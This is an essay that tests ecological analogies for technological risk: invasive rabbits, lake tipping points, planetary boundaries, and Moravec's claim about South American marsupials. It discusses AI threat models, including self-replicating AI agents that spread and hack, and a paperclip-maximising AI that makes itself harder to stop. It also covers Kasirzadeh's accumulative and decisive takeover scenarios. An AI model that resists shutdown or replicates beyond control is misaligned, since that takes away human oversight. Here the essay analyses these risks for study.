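# Ecological disruption as an analogy for the risks of rapid technological change

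## What is being compared and how to test an analogy

People who worry about very powerful technologies often compare them with ecological disruption, a large change in the living world that breaks up existing relations among species or between life and its environment. Most of these technologies are civilizational in scale, meaning they could change how most of humanity lives or whether it survives. Artificial intelligence currently gets the most attention, but writers have made similar comparisons for nanotechnology, genetic engineering, synthetic biology and modern finance. Some writers use the comparison only to make a danger easy to picture, while others use it to make forecasts or to argue for particular laws and institutions.

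One version of the analogy compares a computer program that copies itself from machine to machine without permission to the rabbits that invaded Australia. On Christmas Day 1859, a ship reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for Thomas Austin, an English settler who wanted to hunt them on his estate. Within three years there were thousands. Rabbits then spread across Australia at about 100 kilometres a year, and in some 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in the Iberian Peninsula. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the fastest colonization on record by an introduced mammal. The program might also start as a handful of copies and end up everywhere. Whether the rabbits are evidence for that depends on why they spread and whether the same causes could operate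 in a computer network.

### Four ecological sources

In an analogy, people use a known case, called the source, to reason about another case, called the target. People in this debate use four ecological sources.

One is a shallow lake, which can stay clear for decades while fertilizer washes in from nearby farms. Rooted plants hold down the mud and keep the water clear, which lets light reach them. Once nutrients pass a certain level, algae cloud the water, the plants lose their light and die, and loose mud swirls up, making the water cloudier still. The lake has passed a tipping point, a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state. Resilience is the size of shock a system can absorb without moving to a different state, and a lake can lose much of it with no visible change.

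Another source for the analogy is invasive species, which are species that people have brought to a new region, where they spread and do harm. Most introduced organisms die out or stay local. Alves and colleagues cite an estimate that the few that do spread have cost the world 1.288 trillion US dollars over 50 years.

The Great Oxidation Event is much older. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen that microbes produced as waste began to build up in air that had held almost none. It was probably poisonous to much of the life at the time, but animals later came to depend on it.

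The last source is cumulative human pressure on the Earth, where many farms and factories together may do decisive damage that none does alone. The best-known example is the planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on nine such pressures, set at a cautious distance from suspected danger.

Evidence about one of these sources does little to support an argument based on another. For example, the spread of rabbits can be explained by breeding without any threshold in the landscape, whereas the lake has a threshold but the fertilizer does not multiply.

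### How to judge an argument by analogy

In an argument by analogy, the source and the target are alike in some known respects and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or something close to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for telling good arguments of this kind from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

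Philosophers instead have criteria for judging analogies. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed an influential set in 1966, using terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features that the source has and the target may or may not have. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to infer. Hesse required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being inferred in the target. She also ruled out any analogy in which the source and target are known to differ in something essential. For example, physicists modelled heat as a fluid until they found that heat is not conserved, and conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

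Both demands seem slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted the "electrical fluid" in the laboratory and lightning shared twelve other properties with that fluid. The prediction was a good one even though Franklin knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. What counts as essential also depends on what one wants to infer.

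Paul Bartha's account, published in 2010, builds this in. Bartha requires a clear connection, in the source, between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. This connection, often causal, determines which similarities and differences matter. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. Some differences can even strengthen an analogy. For example, some scientists have cited the microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes to argue for life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica then but a better candidate for life, because the microbes thrive despite the cold, not because of it.

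### The rabbits, step by step

The analogy is meant to support the conclusion that a few copies of a self-copying program, once loose, could spread through the world's computers faster than anyone could remove them. The obvious similarity is that rabbits and the program both multiply. That similarity alone fails Bartha's first demand, because rabbits had been multiplying in Australia for seventy years without invading it. Five domestic rabbits came to Sydney with the first British fleet in 1788, and historical records show over 90 importations before Austin's, at least 30 percent of them releases into the wild. The vast majority of these populations died out or stayed where they were.

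Alves and colleagues sequenced genes from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia, and found that 57 of the 62 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres. If changes to the land alone had triggered the spread, several local populations should have expanded, but only one did. Austin's consignment included wild-caught animals, whereas the earlier stock was mostly tame, and the researchers conclude that this wild ancestry suited the newcomers to life without keepers. They allow that changes to the land may also have helped, since graziers had opened up pasture and killed off predators. One rabbit from Cattai, near Sydney, complicates the genetic explanation. It appears to descend from a separate release of British rabbits that never spread, possibly because Austin's had already occupied the surrounding country.

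The causal link in the source is therefore roughly that an animal spreads beyond control if it can live without human care and is in a place with plenty of food and few enemies. One can then sort the similarities and differences by whether they bear on this link.

| What mattered for the rabbits | Counterpart for a self-copying program | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A few individuals multiplied fast | A few copies can multiply fast | Positive |
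| Pasture offered plentiful food | Very many connected machines have security flaws | Positive |
| The animals could live without keepers | The program may or may not be able to get machines, passwords and money unaided | Neutral |
| Predators were scarce | Security staff and automatic defences may or may not catch it | Neutral |
| Distance, and perhaps a forested mountain range, held rabbits back | Distance hardly matters to data | Negative, but it strengthens the argument |
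| Nobody could change the whole habitat at once | A software maker can repair a flaw on millions of machines within days | Negative, and it weakens the argument |

The last row is the best candidate for a critical difference. The difference is serious, but it doesn't completely break the link, because people leave flaws unrepaired and self-copying code has spread before. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for thirteen risks from superintelligent AI, includes the Stuxnet worm, which spread through ordinary computer networks before sabotaging Iran's uranium centrifuges. Unlike the rabbits, though, Stuxnet was built by people for that purpose.

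Facts about programs might settle the neutral rows, but further study of rabbits will not. Researchers have begun to collect such facts about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which treats these agents as a population with a threshold for takeoff, cites several tests of whether agents can replicate themselves, along with a May 2026 paper by Air and colleagues, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. For programs that can replicate themselves, the rabbit argument passes Bartha's test in a weak form. It gives a reason to take uncontrolled spread seriously but does not show how likely it is.

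### Illustrating, predicting and justifying

That verdict is enough for some uses of the analogy but far too little for others. An analogy needs the least support when it illustrates a possibility, more when it is used to predict an outcome, and the most when it is used to justify a policy.

An analogy can serve as an illustration if the source really happened and nothing known rules out a similar chain of causes in the target. Charles Darwin asked little more of the comparison between animal breeding and natural selection. He thought it made the theory probable "in some very slight degree" and so worth testing against the facts. Rabbits work well as an illustration of fast growth. They also illustrate a less familiar point, that seventy years of harmless introductions were poor evidence about the next one because it differed in the respect that mattered.

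A prediction requires the causal link to hold in the target, and it requires some idea of how often the outcome follows. Arguing from Australia can mislead about how often, because its rabbit invasion is one of the most famous on record. The 90 earlier importations don't supply a usable failure rate either, because there is no reason to think that programs escape and spread in the same proportion as hutch rabbits.

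Justifying a policy takes a further step, because the remedy also has to work in the target. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a simple example: AI might do more harm than good, like cigarettes, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI. Even if the harms are alike, the argument holds only if whatever makes regulation work for cigarettes is also present in AI. The rabbit analogy has a similar gap, since an inspector on the Melbourne docks could have stopped a crate of 24 animals, but a program does not arrive as a physical shipment that an inspector could stop.

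*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found a similar split in 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Copying a nuclear institution such as the International Atomic Energy Agency requires close similarity, and most analyses of that proposal stress how much the two domains differ. Many of the works used the nuclear case more loosely, to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, or to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and these uses require only some similarity. Hatz adds that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Comparisons can affect policy even if no one has checked them this way, and the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* distinguishes five stages at which they do.

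Some people would dispute the ordering of the uses because they think the mere possibility of a bad enough harm justifies action, even without a prediction. The precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm, rests on a similar idea. But whoever proposes a measure still has to show that it would help.

### Postman: "ecological", not "additive"

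An early statement of the comparison, by the media critic Neil Postman, mixes illustration, prediction and policy. In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, Postman (1998) told an audience in Denver that technological change "is not additive; it is ecological". He compared it to a drop of red dye, which colours all the water in a beaker. The printing press likewise changed Europe as a whole, rather than simply adding presses to the old one. In another passage, which bbowman (2024) quotes on a blog, Postman says that he uses "ecological" as environmental scientists do. If the caterpillars are removed from a habitat, the conditions of survival change for everything else that lives there.

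The claim is that a technology alters how existing things act on one another, so nobody can work out its effects by adding its own costs and benefits to the world as it was. This seems right, but it is a fairly modest claim that implies nothing about thresholds or speed. The dye is also a poor picture of an ecosystem, because it spreads passively until the colour is even, whereas caterpillars matter because they eat leaves and birds eat them.

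Postman goes much further. He calls the consequences of technological change "always vast, often unpredictable and largely irreversible", and urges caution for that reason. Neither image supports the "always". Many inventions have disappeared without causing major changes, as most introduced rabbits did, and judging whether people can undo a particular change requires evidence about that change.

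### Barak's objection and the reply to it

Boaz Barak's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) makes a more general complaint, from a computer science perspective, that comparisons are the wrong tool for AI. Barak regards AI built on deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) as fundamentally new, and distrusts any article that says AI will certainly cause some outcome because it is just like something else. Even a good metaphor can fail without warning. Barak thinks human learning is a better model for deep learning than statistics is. But that model suggests that networks should gain a lot from a curriculum, as pupils do, and Barak had yet to see this convincingly demonstrated.

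One of the ideas Barak criticizes, that AI is a new species that will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, is close to the invasion analogy. He has no doubt that some AI will eventually resemble an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most strong AI systems will. He also rejects the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, so that the bigger brain wins. He does accept metaphors as aids to intuition, and he accepts narrower claims that one aspect of AI is like X, or that certain AI systems, used in a certain way, are like X.

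The usual reply is that there are few other places to start when reasoning about unprecedented things. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, written with extensive help from AI, applies this argument to superintelligence. It argues that warnings about it are easy to dismiss as fantasy because nothing like it has ever existed, and that precedents show the feared patterns are real. Its examples include rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes in Guam and rats on oceanic islands. Archaeologists reason similarly. To interpret marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru, they looked to living Peruvian potters, who use such marks to reclaim their work from a shared kiln. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy may be the only way to learn about the past in such cases, though some archaeologists dispute this.

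The reply justifies using analogies as starting points, but it doesn't justify a prediction, and the essay's single sentence on invasive species leaves out the introductions that came to nothing. A starting point can also become a fixed assumption. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched their spectral lines for the matching pattern of frequencies, until quantum mechanics explained the lines in an entirely different way. Barak's narrower kind of statement gives some protection against this. It comes close to meeting Bartha's standard, since both require the arguer to name the particular respect in which two cases are alike, but Bartha also requires a reason to think that this similarity produces the outcome. Experiments can now supply part of that reason for AI agents that copy themselves, but not yet for a superintelligence, where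 the argument depends more on precedents.

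## The view that civilization, like an ecosystem, has safe limits

Some writers think the lake is a better guide to technological danger than the rabbits. Each load of fertilizer leaves the lake slightly less able to recover, until a storm it would once have survived turns it cloudy. They argue that civilization can wear out the same way. It can tolerate fake videos, badly tested trading software, break-ins at power companies and mass surveillance one at a time, but together they use up the trust and spare capacity people need in a crisis. Eventually a modest shock is enough to cause a collapse.

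Bertolami and Nyström (2026), in *Setting up the physical principles of resilience in a model of the Earth System*, describe the mechanism in terms that apply to both ecosystems and societies. When resilience is high, it may take a large shock to push either past its limits, such as a large wildfire for an ecosystem, or a war or a breakdown of supply chains for a society. Gradual changes, such as the break-up of habitats or growing inequality, lower resilience until smaller shocks are enough.

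The stresses may also make one another worse. Bertolami and Nyström write the total human pressure on the Earth, H, as

H = Σ hᵢ + Σ gᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ + …

Each h is one pressure, such as carbon dioxide in the air or the acidity of the oceans, and each g measures how strongly two pressures interact. They cite an estimate that the interaction between those two is about 10 percent as large as their separate contributions. If harms from technology combine in a similar way, assessing them one at a time will underestimate the total, even if every assessment is correct.

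The argument also gives a reason not to be reassured by a good safety record, since a lake can look healthy while its resilience falls. This makes the argument hard to test, because a resilient society and a fragile but lucky one could both go a long time without disaster. Anyone who relies on the argument needs a way to measure the loss of resilience before a collapse. Environmental scientists have tried to develop such a measure for the Earth as a whole.

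### Nine limits for the Earth

In 2009, 29 researchers led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström proposed the planetary boundaries. They used the Holocene, the period since the last ice age, as their reference because it is the only state of the Earth in which civilizations are known to have existed. Conditions were unusually steady during the Holocene. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average global temperature stayed within about half a degree Celsius of its mean from the early days of farming until the Industrial Revolution.

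For each of the nine pressures, the researchers choose one or more control variables, measurable quantities that stand for the human influence. For example, the area of remaining forest stands for every kind of change to the land, because forests had the strongest link to the climate of any land habitat. They then mark two points on each variable's scale. The "safe operating space" is below the lower point, which is the boundary itself. The risk increases between the two points and is high past the upper one.

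The climate boundary has two control variables. These are the concentration of carbon dioxide and radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. Carbon dioxide was at about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialization. Richardson and colleagues put the zone of increasing risk at 350 to 450 ppm, which corresponds to roughly 1 to 2°C of warming, and they set the boundary at the bottom of that range, citing the precautionary principle. The table compares their limits for both variables and for two other boundaries with the latest readings from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an interactive guide to the annual assessment.

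| Control variable | Before industry | Boundary | High risk begins | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 280 | 350 | 450 | 426 |
| Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Phosphorus from fertilizer reaching erodible soils (million tonnes a year) | 0 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing (percent) | 0 | 0 | Not set | No figure; rated high risk |

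The climate's risk category depends on which of two control variables is used. Carbon dioxide is 76 ppm above its boundary, about three quarters of the way through the zone of increasing risk. Radiative forcing, which also accounts for other gases, is twice the level at which high risk begins. The annual assessment places the climate in the high-risk category, but scientists who looked only at carbon dioxide would place it in a milder one.

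The number of crossed boundaries has risen from three in 2009 to six in 2023 and seven in 2026. The latest figure comes from PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places four of the seven in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to living nature, the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Forest loss, freshwater disruption and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Only airborne particles and ozone thinning remain within their limits. Part of the rise comes from scientists measuring things they had not measured in 2009, rather than from worsening conditions.

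### Joining boundaries to catastrophes

These boundaries describe the state of the Earth and don't specify what happens to people when one is crossed. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk start instead with harm to people. They define it as the risk of an event that severely harms humanity worldwide, but they have been vague about how much harm counts. In *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, McLaughlin and Beck (2025) cite one definition that puts the threshold somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths.

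Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, tried to address weaknesses in each paradigm by borrowing from the other. Their framework, Boundary Risk for Humanity and Nature, takes the idea of a threshold with a safety margin in front of it from planetary boundaries, and the use of probabilities from catastrophic risk. Nobody knows exactly where a dangerous threshold lies, so even a cautious boundary only makes crossing the threshold unlikely. Baum and Handoh propose that society first decide what probability of crossing the threshold it will accept, and then calculate the boundary from that.

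Suppose, hypothetically, that scientists thought a dangerous climate threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 350 to 450 ppm. A society willing to accept a 5 percent chance of crossing it would set its boundary at 355 ppm, and one willing to accept 20 percent would choose 370 ppm. In general, if F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below x, the boundary is the value of x at which F(x) equals the accepted risk. Scientists estimate F, but how much risk to accept is not a scientific question.

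They also proposed giving the human system its own boundary, on a scale of human wellbeing, alongside the environmental one. Crossing the environmental boundary risks a catastrophe for nature, and crossing the human one risks a catastrophe for humanity. Researchers can then investigate case by case whether one catastrophe leads to the other.

They chose phosphorus as their case because researchers had treated it as a threat to the environment but not to civilization. Phosphorus from fertilizer washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds growth that uses up the oxygen. Low oxygen makes sediments on the sea floor release more phosphorus, which could keep the process going. The worst outcome is an oceanic anoxic event, in which most ocean life suffocates. In *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2014), a plain-language account of the work, Baum points out that such an event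 is probably impossible for thousands of years, and that civilization might get by without any seafood. Phosphorus use is nearly three times its boundary, which is a serious breach, but it has no obvious route to human collapse. Whether civilization would get by is still uncertain, because seafood is only the most direct loss and no modern society has had to live beside a dead ocean.

McLaughlin and Beck think Baum and Handoh assume too much resilience. As they read the framework, people can cope with crossing a planetary boundary unless flawed institutions turn it into a disaster, for instance through a major failure of supply chains. They argue that caution requires assuming flawed institutions from the start, especially as managing the Earth grows more complex. That correction seems fair for phosphorus or climate.

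It doesn't bring technology into the framework, though. McLaughlin and Beck go through a list of possible global catastrophes and judge that nanotechnology, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) don't relate directly to any planetary boundary. Such technologies could push humanity past the human boundary without changing forests or oceans. The planetary boundaries can therefore serve as a model for thinking about these technologies, but the existing nine limits would give little warning of the risks they pose.

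### How small harms from AI might add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) applies the argument about worn-down resilience to AI. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most writing on the subject describes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system abruptly takes control. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paper clips gains access to the world's factories and power supplies, makes itself harder to stop, and uses up everything people need to live.

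The accumulative hypothesis does not require such a system. Many AI systems do limited damage in different places over a long period, and the damage in one area makes it worse in others. Researchers usually classify these harms, such as invasion of privacy or misinformation, as ethical problems and treat them as separate from the end of civilization. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a mistake, and compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

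Kasirzadeh describes a scenario for 2035 called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilization and rights infringement. It begins with fake videos that people can hardly tell from real ones, which political groups use to sway elections and stir up unrest. Criminals hack networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous germs. Governments expand surveillance, citizens start to censor themselves, and trust in the media and public institutions falls. AI helps create deceptive investments, and automated trading makes sudden financial crashes worse.

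Society still works until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Weakened markets collapse, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people don't believe officials, so order is slow to return. AI errors that were once a nuisance spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may not recover.

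The early steps are believable, and several extend things that already happen. The trigger is the weak part, because a simultaneous blackout of three continents is a large shock that might cause a disaster even in a society with excellent morale and honest media. To support the accumulative hypothesis, the scenario would need to show that society would survive the same attack without the years of erosion, or that a much smaller attack would cause a disaster after those years.

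Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or even preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is evidence for both sides. It caused an estimated 18.2 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, according to figures cited by McLaughlin and Beck, yet states did not collapse and supply chains recovered. Close connections also let countries help one another. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that confronting this complexity is an advantage because it makes people study how systems depend on one another. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the hypothesis easier to test.

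A more basic question is whether the harms accumulate. Carbon dioxide accumulates because nature removes it slowly, so this year's emissions add to those of decades ago. Social damage can heal faster. Viewers learn to doubt videos, companies repair security flaws, and voters sometimes throw out governments that spy on them. The hypothesis holds only if damage occurs faster than repair for many years in several areas at once.

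If AI is gradually weakening society, shocks of similar size should do more damage, or take longer to recover from, as institutions depend more on AI. Steady or shrinking recovery times across a run of cyberattacks and market crashes would count against this view, because they would suggest that repair is keeping up. A finding that the harms stay mostly within their own areas would also count against it. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations of the interactions, leaves the level of the critical threshold to other work, and sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less likely than the decisive one. But nobody has yet offered much reason to think the two routes equally likely. The claim that many AI harms would make some other crisis worse is much better supported than the claim that they would make recovery impossible.

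### Do the planetary limits themselves hold up?

Kasirzadeh's argument lacks a known threshold, and critics have made the same complaint about the planetary boundaries. Biermann and Kim (2020) review a decade of objections in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*. Land use, freshwater use and species loss are sums of many local changes, and scientists have found little evidence that any of them has a global tipping point. One region can run out of water while another floods. The ecologist Montoya and colleagues went further and wrote that the idea of boundaries adds nothing to the understanding of threats to biodiversity and promotes "pernicious policies".

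Rockström and colleagues called such attacks "ill-informed and misguided" and said that the critics confuse boundaries with tipping points. The 2015 update of the framework distinguishes the two and states that some of the nine processes may have no single global threshold. The framework's defenders add that local forests, rivers and species still matter globally because they help the Earth withstand other pressures.

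The reply is correct about the definition, although the confusion is understandable because the 2009 paper used the word "threshold" so freely. But the reply does weaken one common picture of a boundary, as a fence set back from a cliff. Where there is no cliff, and harm simply grows as people clear more forest, where they set the boundary depends on how much harm they are prepared to accept.

Biermann and Kim's other main criticism is about who sets the limits. Almost everyone who wrote the 2009 paper was a natural scientist, and they did not systematically consult governments or citizens. Calling a number a natural boundary rather than a political target moves power from elected policy-makers to experts. Some of the limits also favor some countries over others. Keeping 75 percent of the world's original forest standing requires more of countries that still have forests than of European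 countries that cleared theirs centuries ago.

The scientists who proposed the framework have partly conceded this. In 2009 they acknowledged that how far to stay from danger is partly a value judgement, which depends on how much risk a society will tolerate. In 2015 they said that the framework does not dictate how societies should develop. Åsa Persson, one of those scientists, has since argued with the political theorist Jonathan Pickering that experts can propose boundaries while governments and the public negotiate the targets. Baum and Handoh's method would make that division explicit by stating the value judgement as an accepted probability, which anyone can dispute, instead of leaving it implicit in a number such as 350 ppm.

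Another difficulty for this view is that people have crossed seven limits and civilization continues. In Mongabay's *New study shows Earth may be past the safe operating space* (2023), Katherine Richardson says that crossing the six limits then exceeded "isn't a guarantee of disaster", and compares it to a blood pressure reading. The comparison is partly apt, since high blood pressure raises the risk of harm without determining when it will happen. But doctors know what a given reading means because they have followed very many patients, whereas scientists have only one Earth to study. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that no comprehensive theory yet identifies the point where rising risk becomes very high. Anyone who proposes a limit for civilization has the same problem, with far less history to draw on.

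### What would the limit for a technology measure?

Setting a comparable limit for AI would require a control variable. Richardson and colleagues look for one that captures the most important human influence at the planetary scale and that, ideally, scientists can measure and project into the future. They also need a reference state known to be safe and some evidence of how far one can move from it before harm occurs.

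An obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is relatively easy to measure because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips and developers can count the operations. Models trained with more operations have also generally been more capable. Lawmakers have already used this measure in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which presumed that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

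A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same warming effect whoever emits it, but the effect of a given amount of compute keeps changing. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a finished model can often perform better if it gets more computing time to work on a problem. A limit on training compute fixed today would therefore permit more capable models every year. It also would not account for what a company lets its model do. A system trained with the same amount of compute is far more dangerous with control of a power grid than in a chat window.

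Compute fits the decisive hypothesis better than the accumulative one. If the danger comes from a single extremely capable system, then the size of the largest training run is at least relevant. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, much of the harm could come from cheap video generators and ordinary trading programs that no limit on large runs would touch. Adding up all the compute in the world wouldn't help, since the total would count a weather forecast and a disinformation campaign alike. (It might track AI's use of electricity, but that is a pressure on the Earth and a separate problem.)

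Training compute also has no usable baseline like the Holocene. Scientists can say that 280 ppm of carbon dioxide is compatible with civilization because civilization developed at that level. The equivalent long-tested level for training compute is zero, and a limit of zero would be a ban. Compute is useful for deciding which models to inspect closely, but it can't measure how near a society is to collapse.

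Under the accumulative hypothesis, measuring civilization's remaining resilience may make more sense than measuring the pressure on it. Regulators could, for instance, use drills to test how many days hospitals, banks and power companies could keep going if an AI service that they all use stopped working. A fall in that number would be a warning whatever the cause. The drills would miss damage to trust, which is harder to measure and plays a large part in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

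The planetary boundaries already include one limit on technology, for novel entities, which covers synthetic chemicals and other things that would not exist on Earth without people. The limit applies to the percentage of synthetic chemicals that people release without adequate safety testing, and is set at zero. This avoids having to find a safe tonnage for each of hundreds of thousands of substances. A counterpart for AI would be the share of powerful systems that companies release without adequate testing, and for synthetic biology it might be the share of DNA orders that suppliers fill without screening for dangerous sequences. Either would be easier to defend than a limit on compute, because it doesn't depend on knowing where a threshold lies. The difficulty would be deciding what testing is adequate, especially for AI. Chemists can test a substance that stays the same after its release,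 while an AI system may behave differently once people give it new tools or connect it to other systems.

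## The view that a new technology can act like an invading species

Some writers who compare new technologies to invasive species worry about machines, programs or engineered organisms that copy themselves and need things people also need, such as energy, land and raw materials. A synthetic chemical can spread far from the factory, but its quantity is limited to what people make. Technologies that copy themselves may not have that limit. They might displace people without being hostile to them or even detecting them, just as rabbits in Australia ate the grass that native animals needed without being hostile to those animals.

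### Moravec's marsupials

Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a blunt early version of the argument. It reached a wide audience when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). The passage had alarmed him.

Moravec writes, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." His example is South America, which the sea once separated from North America. Marsupials, or pouched mammals, filled the ecological roles there that rats, deer and tigers fill elsewhere. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals moved south. According to Moravec, they had only slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, yet they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought superior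 robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market.

Joy's own contribution was to stress that robots, unlike bombs, can replicate themselves. He saw the same danger in engineered organisms and in nanobots, which are robots of molecular size. He added that making any of the three might require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

The three technologies don't fit the comparison equally well. An engineered microbe is alive, so it could literally be an invasive species. Some biologists worry about this with "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Self-copying nanobots remain hypothetical. Computer programs do copy themselves, but Joy considered this a nuisance that at worst took down a machine or a network. He feared robots more because they could do damage in the physical world.

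### How prices could do the harm

In Moravec's scenario, robot-run industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space and, without attacking anyone, drive prices so high that people can't afford to live.

A small model, which is not Moravec's own, shows when this would happen. Suppose that everything people buy ultimately takes some scarce resource, say energy, at a price of p per unit. A person needs s units to stay alive for a year. A machine that does the same year's work uses m units, including what it takes to build and repair it. Unless customers specifically want a human, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, so the yearly wage can't go above pm. Staying alive costs ps. People can therefore live on their wages only if

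pm ≥ ps, which means m ≥ s.

In this model, wage earners are ruined once machines need fewer resources to do a person's work than the person needs to live. No level of prices helps them after that, because the price cancels out of the comparison. The condition is plausible. A human body runs on only about 100 watts, but crops turn so little sunlight into food that solar panels on the same field would supply many times as much energy. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that work pays enough to eat, even if, as economists often reply, it means there will always be work for people.

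High prices hurt people who live on savings but enrich anyone who owns land or power stations. This is a large difference from the case of South America's marsupials, which owned nothing that could rise in value. If ordinary people held shares in the robot industries, the same process that destroyed their wages would raise their income.

Moravec saw a similar way out. Because real markets are not completely free, governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Joy reports that Moravec thought humanity's main job this century was to keep those industries cooperative by passing laws that they be "nice", but still expected robots to succeed us in the end. So the argument depends on whether people's legal claims would hold against industries much richer and more capable than the governments taxing them, which the fossil record can't help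 us judge because animals made no legal claims.

### What the fossils show

Moravec is also wrong about South America's mammals. The continent's equivalents of deer were hoofed mammals, not marsupials, and they lived alongside sloths, armadillos and a large family of native rodents. The animals closest to Moravec's description were the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of marsupials, one of which had sabre teeth.

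The timing is off by a factor of about a thousand. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) analysed nearly 20,000 fossil finds from both continents, using statistical methods that correct for North America's much better fossil record. The exchange of animals, which biologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange, began about 10 million years ago, before the isthmus was complete, and peaked after 2.5 million years ago. But the number of native genera (groups of closely related species) in South America fell by 52 percent between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, which ran from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, so much of the loss came before the main wave of northern arrivals. North America's native genera fell by 25 percent in the same period.

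The sparassodonts died out between 4.5 and 3.3 million years ago. Some northern carnivores had already arrived, but they diversified only afterwards, in what Carrillo and colleagues describe as an ecological space left empty. Fossils don't give a very precise date for the extinction of any one species, so northerners may have displaced some natives quickly in some places. But there is no fossil evidence that the whole process took only a few thousand years.

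Moravec's explanation, that slightly better animals outcompeted slightly worse ones, also fits the evidence poorly. Today 45 percent of South America's mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 percent of North America's, excluding Central America, have southern ancestors. But northern genera spread south at nearly the same rate as southern genera spread north, and they did not diversify significantly faster after arriving. The exchange was lopsided because more of South America's natives went extinct, which left fewer to go north.

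Carrillo acknowledges in TheScienceBreaker's *The puzzling history of South American mammals* that it is still unclear why they went extinct. The climate became cooler and drier, and a meteorite struck what is now Argentina about 3.3 million years ago, around the time the Pampas grasslands lost 37 percent of their genera.

In *No evidence for niche competition*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024) looked for competition where one would most expect it, between the southern sabre-tooth *Thylacosmilus* and two sabre-toothed cats of northern origin. One of the cats lived in rather different climates. The other could tolerate the same climates, but no one has found it in Argentina, the only place where *Thylacosmilus* is known to have lived. The evidence is thin, with just 20 records of *Thylacosmilus*, but it agrees with several earlier studies, some of which found that sparassodonts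 had been dying out at a high rate for more than 10 million years before they disappeared.

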